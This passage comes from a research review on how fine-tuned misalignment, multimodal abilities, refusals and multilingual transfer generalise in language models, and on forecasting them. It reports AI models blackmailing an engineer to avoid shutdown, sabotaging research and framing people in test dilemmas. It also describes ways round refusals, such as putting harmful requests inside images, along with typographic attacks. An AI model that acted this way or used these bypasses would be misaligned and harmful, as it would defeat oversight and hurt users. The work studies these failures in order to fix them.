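Nadaf tested whether the structure behind this spread exists before any bad fine-tuning. An unmodified model with 14 billion parameters was given the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. The differences between its internal states in the two cases had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing this common part throughout fine-tuning on bad examples lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the common part to the unmodified model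 raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that one can block the spread without blocking the narrow behaviour too.

### Three attention heads

Two models may represent misalignment similarly but produce it with different parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to test for shared parts. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations.

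Each layer of this model has 16 attention heads, which work in parallel. For each fine-tuned copy, the researchers measured a misalignment direction, the average difference between the model's internal states on misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted the output of one head at a time from the copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's internal states along that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. Three random sets of five heads would almost never have even one in common.

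To see whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with those heads' output in the original model. The table gives misalignment rates in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

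The three common heads were also partly interchangeable. Transplanting their output from one copy to another restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the copies rely on some of the same parts, but it comes from only nine test prompts. All three copies also started from the same model and learned from bad advice.

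### Advice and code

Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets have nearly the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found this for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77. But the similarity between the directions of the medical model and a model trained on insecure code was −0.04, so they were nearly orthogonal. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

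Format accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, it produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice. Across their models and datasets, changing only the format roughly halved the misalignment rate.

Li and colleagues conclude that misalignment depends on the training data and is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona. They found that misalignment weakened steadily as questions became less similar to the training data, which may help with forecasting it. A model they had only told to act evil did not show this pattern.

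Their results do not rule out a role for the toxic persona feature, which was also active in the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code. A misalignment direction is an average of everything that differs between two sets of answers, including style, so two models could share an important feature and still have different directions. But the results count against a single cause that explains every case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds behavioural evidence from eight models and 13 datasets that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. I think the evidence best supports common causes among models trained on similar kinds of data.

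### Well-learned tasks spread more

If damage spreads through shared parts of a network, it should spread further when more of the network is shared. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first reported evidence of this in May 2026, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made a synthetic dataset with five topics and six tasks. Each prompt was a sequence of abstract steps, and the task determined which steps belonged in the answer. Every task had two acceptable answers, for example the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned.

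They trained a small model in stages:

1. It learned from examples of every task in every topic.
2. It learned to give the aligned answer everywhere.
3. Separate copies learned to give the misaligned answer for one task in one topic.

The researchers then counted how often each copy gave the misaligned answer on the same task in a new topic. Misalignment spread less for tasks that the model had learned less well, as measured by its accuracy after the second stage. A poorly learned task may also be harder to corrupt even in the trained topic, so the researchers divided the spread by the effect in that topic. The pattern was then weaker but still there.

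One proposed explanation is that a model performs a well-learned task with the same computations in every topic, so changing them for one topic changes them for all. For a poorly learned task, it may use separate computations for each topic. If this holds for large models, the sharing that makes a model more capable would also cause damage in one topic to spread to more of the others.

Six tasks and a toy model in which neither answer is harmful are limited evidence for that conclusion. Skill was also not the only influence. On the hardest task in a second invented dataset, the spread to other topics roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%, when the first stage contained more misaligned answers.

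Askin and colleagues also worked with real language, combining each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task, so a model trained to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

### When the good answers were longer

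Several groups have reported that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues suppressed it with 200 harmless examples, and Askin and colleagues reversed it with aligned data from almost any combination of topic and task. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues looked more closely by training one model on alternating bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice no longer had much effect.

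The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, so the model may have been responding partly to length. Matching the lengths removed most of the rapid recovery, and bad advice could then misalign the recovered model again. Other reports of quick recovery need the same check for length.

Rao and colleagues also tested a proposed internal signature of misalignment, a sudden change in the direction in which training moves the parameters. They saw a spike early in the first phase of bad training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur when they misaligned the model again.

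Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, so their criticism does not cast doubt on it. It also does not apply to the experiments in which changing features or heads changed behaviour, because the signature Rao and colleagues tested was a pattern in the parameters during training. It does weaken the claims that misalignment arrives in a sudden, detectable shift and that a few good examples permanently remove it.

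The finding about apparent purpose is also uncertain. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material, and this time the teaching version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). These rates are low and come from a single model, and the model may be too small to show the original difference.

Rao and colleagues noticed another difference between emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals after multilingual fine-tuning. Their misaligned models showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, and gave misaligned answers mostly to innocent questions. A model that suggests robbing a bank to someone short of money could therefore pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

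## Do abilities and safeguards transfer between text, images and speech?

A chatbot that accepts photographs or recordings usually learned most of its abilities, including when to refuse, from text. Its developers then connect it to a second network that turns pictures or sound into vectors, and train the combined system on a much narrower set of tasks. Many of the abilities learned from text also work with images or sound, even though they were never trained in that medium. Refusals carry over less reliably, and with images their reliability depends heavily on whether the harmful part of the request is in words.

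### Two ways to join media

One method trains a separate encoder for each medium on matched pairs, such as photographs and their captions, so that matching items get similar vectors. OpenAI used this method to train CLIP, announced in 2021, on pictures and text from the internet. CLIP can label a photograph by finding the written description with the most similar vector.

The other method starts from a trained language model. An image encoder produces a vector for each patch of a picture, and a small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture as if it were extra words. In the simplest version, developers train only the projector and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged.

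### Sound and text meet through pictures

In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) used the first method to join six media: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, heat images and motion-sensor readings. Six media make 15 pairs, but the researchers had training data for only the five that include images, such as video frames with their soundtracks. They took image and text encoders that others had trained on billions of captioned pictures, kept these fixed, and trained the remaining encoders to match the image vectors.

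For an image with vector q and its own sound with vector k, training reduces

−log [exp(q · k / τ) / (exp(q · k / τ) + Σ exp(q · kⱼ / τ))],

where the kⱼ are the vectors for sounds that belong to other images, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences count. The result is close to zero when the image is much more similar to its own sound than to the others. Barking then ends up near pictures of dogs. The words "a barking dog" are already near those pictures, so the sound and the words end up near each other, although no training example linked them.

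Images play the same role in ImageBind as English does in translation systems trained only on pairs that include English, a parallel Girdhar and colleagues also draw. But ImageBind's training directly rewards similar vectors, whereas in translation similar vectors are at most a side effect.

ImageBind chose the right written label 66.9% of the time on a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, where guessing would score about 3%. An earlier model trained on sounds with written labels scored 68.6%, and the best specialised system scored 97.0%. A harder test was to find the one recording among about a thousand that fits a written description. ImageBind succeeded 6.0% of the time, twice the rate of a model trained on automatically matched sounds and text but half that of a system trained specifically for the task. In these 2023 results, as in those for Portuguese and Spanish, the untrained pairing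 clearly works, but direct training works better.

### Speech tasks that no speech training covered

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the second method for sound in *SALMONN*, a model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. They connected two audio encoders, one of them from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, to Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. They trained only the connecting network and a small adapter inside Vicuna, together about 0.24% of the parameters. The training covered 12 tasks, including transcription, describing sounds and translating English speech into Chinese.

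They then tested tasks outside this training. For most of these tasks, they also gave Vicuna a Whisper transcript of the speech, which shows what the language model could already do with text. The translation scores are in BLEU and the others are percentages correct.

| Untrained task | SALMONN before a final training stage | SALMONN after it | Vicuna with a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech into German | 19.7 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
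| English speech into Japanese | 22.0 | 22.7 | 15.6 |
| Extracting keywords | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Picking out requested details | 33 | 41 | 46 |
| Answering spoken questions | 19 | 41 | 77 |
| Answering spoken questions about background sounds | 2 | 50 | not tested |

Vicuna could do the first five tasks from a transcript, so the language model's existing ability explains most of what looks new in those rows. SALMONN connected speech to that ability, but lost almost half of it on spoken questions. Translation is an exception, since SALMONN beat the transcript method. It had been trained to translate speech into Chinese, which may have helped with German and Japanese. The last row is harder to attribute to Vicuna alone, because a transcript leaves out the background sounds. But Tang and colleagues built that test themselves and had no other system to compare with.

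Before a tiny final training stage, SALMONN followed the instruction in only 29% of the spoken-question tests, and it sometimes responded as if asked for a transcript. The researchers call this *task over-fitting*. As in off-target translation, training had made one kind of output so probable that the instruction had less effect on the model's response.

Training on just twelve stories about audio clips raised the figure from 29% to 98%. SALMONN had generated the stories itself with its adapter turned down. Halving the adapter's strength also brought out the missing abilities without further training, though it made performance on the trained tasks worse. So the abilities were present before the final stage, and an ordinary test would have missed them. Training on stories without the audio hardly helped, and neither did training on long transcripts. The model needed examples that paired audio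 with long, varied answers.

### Recognising a bird without the word "bird"

Vicuna was trained on a lot of German text, so translating speech into German is a fairly easy case. A stricter test removes a concept from the visual training altogether. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) trained projectors on yes-or-no questions about photographs of 1,216 kinds of thing, such as "Is there a crow in this image?". They left out every question about the 53 broader categories, such as birds, tools and vegetables, then tested the models on them. Their image encoder had never been trained on text, so it could not have learned the word "bird" from captions.

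The researchers scored answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. Always giving the more common answer scored 39.2. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the system scored 78.4 on the categories missing from its visual training. In smaller versions, replacing the language model's learned representations with random ones reduced performance to near chance, so the knowledge that crows are birds came from text.

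Xu and colleagues tested whether the language model applies that knowledge as a rule, such as "if the picture contains a crow, it contains a bird", by mixing up the labels in the training data. When they labelled penguins as crows and eagles as cardinals, the score stayed at 79.8. When they labelled kayaks as crows and hummus as cardinals, it fell to 50.0, about what random guessing would give. A rule would apply equally in both cases, but the things labelled as birds look alike only in the first. With the correct labels, categories whose members looked more alike also transferred better, while how well the language model knew a category from text made no detectable difference.

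Transfer between media therefore seems to require some agreement between the two representations before a projector connects them. If pictures of birds already lie close together, a simple projector can map them all to the region where the language model represents words about birds. If the pictures are scattered, the projector may learn a separate shortcut for each label, which is enough to answer the training questions but conveys nothing else about birds.

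### A plural learned from pictures

Language models learn grammar from which words occur together. For example, "dogs" appears with "are" and "these", so a model could learn to use plurals correctly by memorizing many such pairings, without any general notion of plural. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this by giving a model information about plurality through pictures alone.

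Researchers added two invented words to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images. One word appeared with pictures of a single made-up creature and the other with pictures of two. The captions were otherwise identical ("Look at the ..."), so nothing in the text showed which word was plural. Training changed only the vectors for the two new words, and the researchers repeated it from 50 random starting points. They then tested whether the model favored "jumps" after the first word and "jump" after the second. The test used 2,800 pairs of sentences, with up to three other nouns between the new word and the verb.

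The smaller model chose correctly 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs. It did better with real nouns. During training, the new vectors moved towards those of real singular and plural nouns. Changes inside the model that switched the verb for real nouns also switched it for the new ones. These changes worked about equally well whether the model had learned the words from pictures or from ordinary sentences (the difference was not significant, p = 0.65).

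This is good evidence that pictures and text feed into the same representation of number. It is weaker evidence of an untrained ability, because Qwen3-VL had surely been trained on many pictures of several things with plural captions. Only the new words were untrained, since the model had already learned to link "more than one" with the plural. The study also covers only two small models from one family, and only English.

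### Pictures that improve work with text

Training on images can also change how a model performs on text alone. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models long written lists of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and then asked about one of them. Qwen3-8B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly, while its image-trained version, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 76.0% correctly. The two released models may differ in ways other than image training, so the researchers reproduced the effect in a small model they trained themselves.

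That model read descriptions of coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), then a list saying which item went with which shape, and had to name the item that went with a colour. The researchers trained it on at most eight shapes at a time, and it got 37.2% right when given more than eight. They then trained it on the same task with pictures instead of descriptions, and after that on a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on text problems with more than eight shapes rose to 69.5%.

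Buzeta and colleagues traced the change to how the model connects a colour with a shape. After training on text, it relied on position, in effect storing that the answer went with the third shape in the list. This method fails when the list is longer than any in training. Pictures have no fixed reading order, so the model had to match on content instead, and it kept doing so when it was given text again.

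Pictures also take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so practice with long inputs might have been enough to produce the gain. To test this, the researchers trained the text model with meaningless filler between the shapes. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 57.5%, nearly two-thirds of the gain from pictures. Combining pictures and filler gave 83.6%. Images therefore helped in their own right, but much of the improvement came from breaking a bad habit, which mostly doesn't require images.

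### An apple labelled "iPod"

Sharing representations between media also causes mistakes. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied individual neurons in the part of CLIP that processes images. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs. Later layers receive much the same signal from an object and from its written name, so a written name can outweigh the object beside it.

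CLIP's developers noticed that it was learning to read. Captions often refer to words visible in a picture, so reading helps the model match captions to pictures. CLIP also responded to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although its training data had been filtered to English. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether foreign text had got past the filter or the familiar alphabet had made the words easy to learn.

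*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured the error by adding short words to 1,000 ordinary photographs, covering 7% to 8% of each. Adding "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as a waste container, and adding "shark" made it classify 62.2% as a great white shark. Without the words, it classified 74.2% correctly. The test slightly exaggerates the error because CLIP had to pick one object from a list that had no option such as "a dog with a word written on it".

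The error has shrunk in large chatbots but persists in models like CLIP. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) took 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words, and made each model choose between the object and the word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-like models. It fell by 8.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.7 for GPT-4o, which are no longer recent.

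In their results for LLaVA, a family of open models built on one of CLIP's image encoders, the encoder alone lost 65 points. It lost 41 when attached to a 13-billion-parameter language model and 14 when attached to one with 34 billion. The image representation was the same each time, so the larger language model must have made better use of it. Larger models don't always lose less, though, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lost more than the 4-billion one.

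Another repair changes the image encoder itself. *Dyslexify* identifies a set of attention heads in the later half of CLIP's layers that carry written text into its summary of the picture. Switching them off improved accuracy on mislabelled images by up to 22%, without retraining. This suggests that, at least in CLIP, some of the components that process written text are separate from those that recognise objects, even though both feed the same representation.

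### When the harm is in the picture

If a picture of a thing and the word for it produced the same signal throughout a model, refusals learned from text should work for images too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares refusal rates in ten models that accept images. When the text of a request was harmful, five models refused more than 90% of the time, whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. When the image was harmful and the text harmless, nine models refused less than 26% of the time.

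That second figure is not a failure rate, because some people, such as content moderators, have good reason to ask harmless questions about disturbing pictures. It is more informative to compare responses to different kinds of image under the same neutral prompt. In that test, the models refused 10% to 93% of harmful photographs and 61% to 100% of images that showed harmful text. The paper's explanation is that a model which can read the words in an image passes them to the mechanism that already refuses harmful text. The reading ability that led a model to classify an apple as an iPod therefore also helps extend a safeguard to images, but a photograph without words may never trigger it.

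A model that can read a harmful request does not always refuse it. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three models that reason in writing before they answer, each on 100 harmful requests. All three had a safety reminder in their instructions. The table gives their compliance rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful request in text | Harmful request in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0 | 51.5 |
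| R1-OneVision | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0 | 21.0 |

As with GPT-4 in Zulu, poor comprehension cannot explain the higher rates, and this again looks like mismatched generalization. Because the models were given a written safety reminder, the figures show only that such a reminder protects less well against harm in images than in text, not how the models behave without one. LLaVA-CoT did worst on images despite its perfect score on text, so its text score alone would not have predicted this result.

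### A picture of nothing

An image can affect refusals even when it has no content. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a blank image to harmful and harmless requests and analyses the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request from how readily it refuses. If H is the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the standard measures are

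separation = z(H) − z(F) and threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, and with a blank image 97% and 40%. Its separation is 2.1 in both cases, but its threshold drops from −0.22 to −0.81. It has become no better at recognising harm and simply refuses more of everything.

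The real models showed this kind of pattern. When an image was added, some refused many more harmless requests, while others refused fewer harmful ones. Wherever the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly, they moved in the same direction. A photograph had the same effect as a blank image, but extra text of the same length mostly had none. The image also changed refusals when it came after the request. In that position it could not affect how the model represented the request's words, so it must have acted on the later decision to answer or refuse.

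This partly conflicts with the steady refusal rates in five of the ten models above, but those models already refused more than 90% of harmful requests, which left little room for a rise. Two of the other models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* fit the threshold account better. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests without an image and between 88% and 99% with any image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when the image was harmful. In about half the cases where it changed its answer, it mentioned the image before complying, so the image's content seems to have mattered there as well.

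### Spoken requests

None of these rates can be assumed to hold for speech. A transcript-based system gives the language model ordinary text, so the model's text refusals should mostly apply, apart from transcription errors. A system like SALMONN gives the language model vectors that were not part of its safety training, and none of the 15 tasks in Tang and colleagues' evaluation tested whether it would refuse a harmful spoken request. They found that after training on speech, Vicuna could still answer questions but was much less likely to do so when the questions were spoken. The same could happen to refusals, which is a reason to test them.

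## How well can transfer be predicted before deployment?

Developers can't test every combination of language, task and medium, so it would help to forecast how a model will do on the ones they leave out. Researchers can predict a model's average error on text quite accurately before training it, using its size and the mixture of languages in its data. That error is often a good guide to the model's skill on a task, but not to behaviour such as whether it will refuse a harmful request. Other methods of forecasting behaviour are much less developed.

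### Counting Spanish text towards Portuguese

Loss is a model's average error on text. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

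A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models they have trained, so that they can predict the loss of one they haven't. The best known, the Chinchilla law of 2022, was designed for a single pool of text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model, because nobody can fully predict text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

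With several languages, it is not obvious what to count as D, since Spanish text may help a model with Portuguese, but less than Portuguese text does. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replace D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other).

- D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, which count in full.
- Dᵢ is the number of tokens in one of three other languages, chosen because they most often appeared alongside the target in training. Each has its own transfer weight, τᵢ. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Portuguese, five Spanish tokens would be worth one Portuguese token.
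- D_other is the number of tokens in all remaining languages, which share one weight.
- S is a discount for repeated text.

The discount matters because some languages have so little text that a model reads it many times. If a language has U different tokens, S(D) equals D until the model has read them all once. After that,

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ],

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented λ of 0.5, three passes through the text count as 2.26, and no number of passes can count as more than three.

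Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They tested the law on runs they had not used to fit it, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table also includes a 2024 law by He and colleagues, which assumes that a language helps only other languages in its family.

| Law | R² on the largest models | R² on unseen language mixtures |
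|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues' family law | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with all other languages as one group | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with separate weights for three languages | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The law predicted a larger model's loss just as well when it counted the other languages as a single group as when it distinguished between them. Distinguishing between them did improve its predictions for unseen mixtures. The researchers tested this by fitting the law to models trained on one language, on two, or on a standard mixture of about 420, and then predicting the loss for other mixtures. The law had to combine what it captured about individual languages, and it did this well, explaining 82% of the variation, compared with 66% when it grouped the other languages together.

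### A score for each pair of languages

The researchers also measured how much each language helps another. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and another on an even mix of two languages, then checked how many tokens the second needed to reach the same loss in the target language. If d is the first number and b the second, the score is

transfer = (2d − b) / d.

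If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. If it needs 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63) / 42 = +0.5. That model was trained on 31.5 billion tokens of each language, so the other language's tokens replaced 10.5 billion tokens of the target language. If it needs 100 billion, the score is about −0.38, which means interference.

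*ATLAS* presents these scores as a matrix of 38 by 38 languages. The researchers measured only 80 or 90 of the 1,444 entries (the paper gives both figures), all between ten widely used languages such as English, Hindi and Japanese. They estimated the rest from how fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language changed its loss in another, although the paper describes all the entries as measured. On the measured pairs, such estimates had an R² of 0.85. This is weak evidence of their accuracy for smaller languages such as Urdu and Pashto, which the matrix shows interfering with every other language.

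Language pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so even a shared script usually didn't make up for losing half of the target-language text. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, and French for 16.

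The scores often differed by direction. Across all pairs, the correlation between how much language A helped B and how much B helped A was −0.11, close to none. Languages that share a family and script, such as French and Spanish, usually helped each other. But in general, a forecast for one direction can't be assumed to hold for the other. Refusals also transferred differently by direction when Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a model in English or in Latvian.

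Transfer also depends on model size and training data. Larger models showed less interference. The gap between helpful and harmful pairs appeared early in training and changed little afterward. For a single language, starting from a multilingual model initially worked better than training from scratch, but the advantage was gone after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

Developers can also estimate how much larger a model and its training data must be to add languages. According to Longpre and colleagues, a model that supports four times as many languages equally well must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, because training on one language improves performance in others.

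### Two rival laws

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, handle transfer with an interaction term. They ask what share of the training data a language would need if it got no help from the others. For language i with an actual share rᵢ, this effective share is

rᵢ + (Σ αⱼᵢ rⱼ) · (1 − exp(−ηᵢ rᵢ)),

where αⱼᵢ is the strength of transfer from language j, and ηᵢ sets how much text language i needs before it can make full use of the others. Suppose Arabic makes up 10% of the data, the sum over the other languages is 0.05 and η is 20. The effective share is then 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.86, or about 14%. The α values shrink as the total amount of data grows, because Guo and colleagues found that languages depend less on one another when each has plenty of text.

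The law closely fitted results for models trained on up to 100 billion tokens (R² from 0.978 to 0.992). It also predicted results for models trained on a trillion tokens, which is a better test, with an R² of 0.936 to 0.964. Ignoring transfer lowered R² to between 0.65 and 0.77. The law was less accurate below 25 billion tokens, where transfer was unstable.

The law also doesn't work for a language that is absent from training. If rᵢ is zero, the effective share is zero too, and the predicted loss is infinite. That can't be right, since a model trained on Spanish can predict a fair amount of Portuguese text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their law covers only languages in the training data.

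Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, borrow a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. A language's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it lowers the loss, taken over every order in which the languages could be added. Suppose that training on Japanese alone lowers the loss on Chinese text by 0.2, training on Chinese alone lowers it by 1.0, and training on both lowers it by 1.1. Japanese contributes 0.2 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, so its value is 0.15. The value for Chinese is 0.95, and the two values add up to the total reduction of 1.1.

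The researchers rescale these values so that the most helpful language has a value of 1, and write the rescaled value of language i for language j as φᵢⱼ. Their law is

loss in language j = (Chinchilla loss) · (Σ pᵢ φᵢⱼ)^−γ,

where pᵢ is each language's share of the data. Calculating exact values for ten languages would mean training 1,023 models, but an approximation needs only one small model. Values from models with 50 million and 243 million parameters were nearly identical, so developers may be able to measure transfer cheaply and reuse the result for a larger model.

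Cao and colleagues tested the family law by holding Chinese at 5% of the data and varying only the amounts of Japanese and Spanish. The three languages belong to different families, so the family law predicts no change in Chinese. The family law's R² was zero or below, while the Shapley law's reached 0.931. Japanese helped Chinese much more than Spanish did, probably because Japanese and Chinese share many written words.

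Cao and colleagues also used several laws to choose a mixture of ten languages, then trained a model on each mixture. The total loss over the ten languages was 24.11 with the Shapley law, 24.75 with the family law and 25.35 with ATLAS. Giving every language an equal share resulted in a loss of 24.44, lower than with the family law or ATLAS. A law can predict most mixtures well and still lead to a bad choice, because a search for the lowest predicted loss tends to find mixtures whose loss the law underestimates. The comparison doesn't settle which law is best, because Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, used small models and left out Guo and colleagues' law.

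All these results are weakest for languages with little text. When Cao and colleagues tested random mixtures, they excluded any that had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer for a language, because training became unstable. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has only 770 million tokens of Swahili.

### From loss to test scores

Before multilingual scaling laws, researchers tried to predict task performance from facts about the languages. LangRank, a 2019 tool by Lin and colleagues, ranked possible training languages for a task in another language. Cao and colleagues cite its finding that transfer depends largely on distances between languages, such as geographic and syntactic distance. More recent predictors use the model itself. For example, Al Ali and colleagues predicted translation quality from how closely each language's vectors matched those for English.

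Another approach is to predict the loss first and then convert it into a test score. Cao and colleagues used

accuracy = a · exp(−loss) + b,

with a and b estimated separately for each test and language. They tried ten combinations, covering commonsense reasoning, story endings and working out what a pronoun refers to. The average R² was 0.91. The fit was nearly perfect for English commonsense reasoning (0.996) but only 0.675 for Japanese pronouns. To estimate a and b, a developer already needs test scores from several models in that language, so the method is better suited to predicting the next model than a new task.

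A data mixture that is good for reducing loss may be poor for a particular task. The Shapley law's mixture for minimising total loss over ten languages was 26% English. Its mixture for maximising average accuracy on the commonsense test in five languages was 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. This second mixture scored highest, but only with 35.6% against 34.3% for equal shares, and better results in English may have hidden worse ones in other languages. Guo and colleagues' mixture was the best of five on 13 of 14 benchmarks, but equal shares did better on the other, a test of knowledge in Chinese.

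### Why a good loss forecast says little about refusals

Whether a model refuses depends on a few tokens that hardly affect its average loss. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability that a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal from 90% to 10%. The loss on the refusal's first token rises by 2.2, a large increase. But if a test text of 20 million tokens contains ten such places, the average loss rises by only about 0.000001. No scaling law predicts loss accurately enough to reveal a change that small, and ordinary web text contains few refusals.

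Scaling laws also predict the result of pretraining, while most refusals come from the safety training that follows. A scaling law takes into account only a model's size and pretraining data. Removing the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed neither, but it made the model answer most harmful requests. After English-only safety training, the same model was also less safe in Slovenian than a smaller one, although a scaling law would normally predict a lower loss for the larger model.

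The factors that predict transfer differ between loss, instruction-following and refusals. A shared script and language family help with loss, but Shaham and colleagues found that similarity between languages made little difference to how well instruction-following transferred. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained refusals in French, Italian ended up less protected than any other language they tested, even though the two are closely related. Nobody has shown that the *ATLAS* matrix, which measures transfer in loss, also predicts where refusals will carry over.

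### Internal states or past results

A developer can forecast a trained model's behaviour from measurements of its internals or from its results on other tests. Internal measurements require access to the model's parameters, sentences with the same meaning in each language, and some test results to establish how the measurements relate to behaviour. The developer can then make forecasts for a new language without anyone writing harmful requests or grading answers in it.

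Predicting transfer before deployment works fairly well for knowledge and translation. Blum and colleagues' unification score identified good training runs about as well as a small test across languages did. The evidence is less encouraging for refusals, because the silhouette score for Llama 3.1 did not predict the problem in Yoruba.

Outsiders can use past results to predict transfer in commercial models because this doesn't require access to the parameters, but someone has to collect and grade the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues' equation worked fairly well for a language it had no data for, but less well for a new family of models. A developer could address this by testing the new model in a few languages and using those scores to predict its performance in the others.

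The harder problem is that the equation assumes an unseen language is about as difficult as a typical one. It therefore can't identify languages in which a model is unusually weak, as GPT-4 was in Zulu, and those are the most important ones to find in a safety forecast. An internal measurement might provide an estimate of each language's difficulty, but the measurement described above would have been wrong about Yoruba.

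Reading a model's answers may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to inspect internal states directly, and says interpretability should also help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

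### Training that carried over, and training that didn't

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how good behaviour generalises. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to fix this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

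| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1 |
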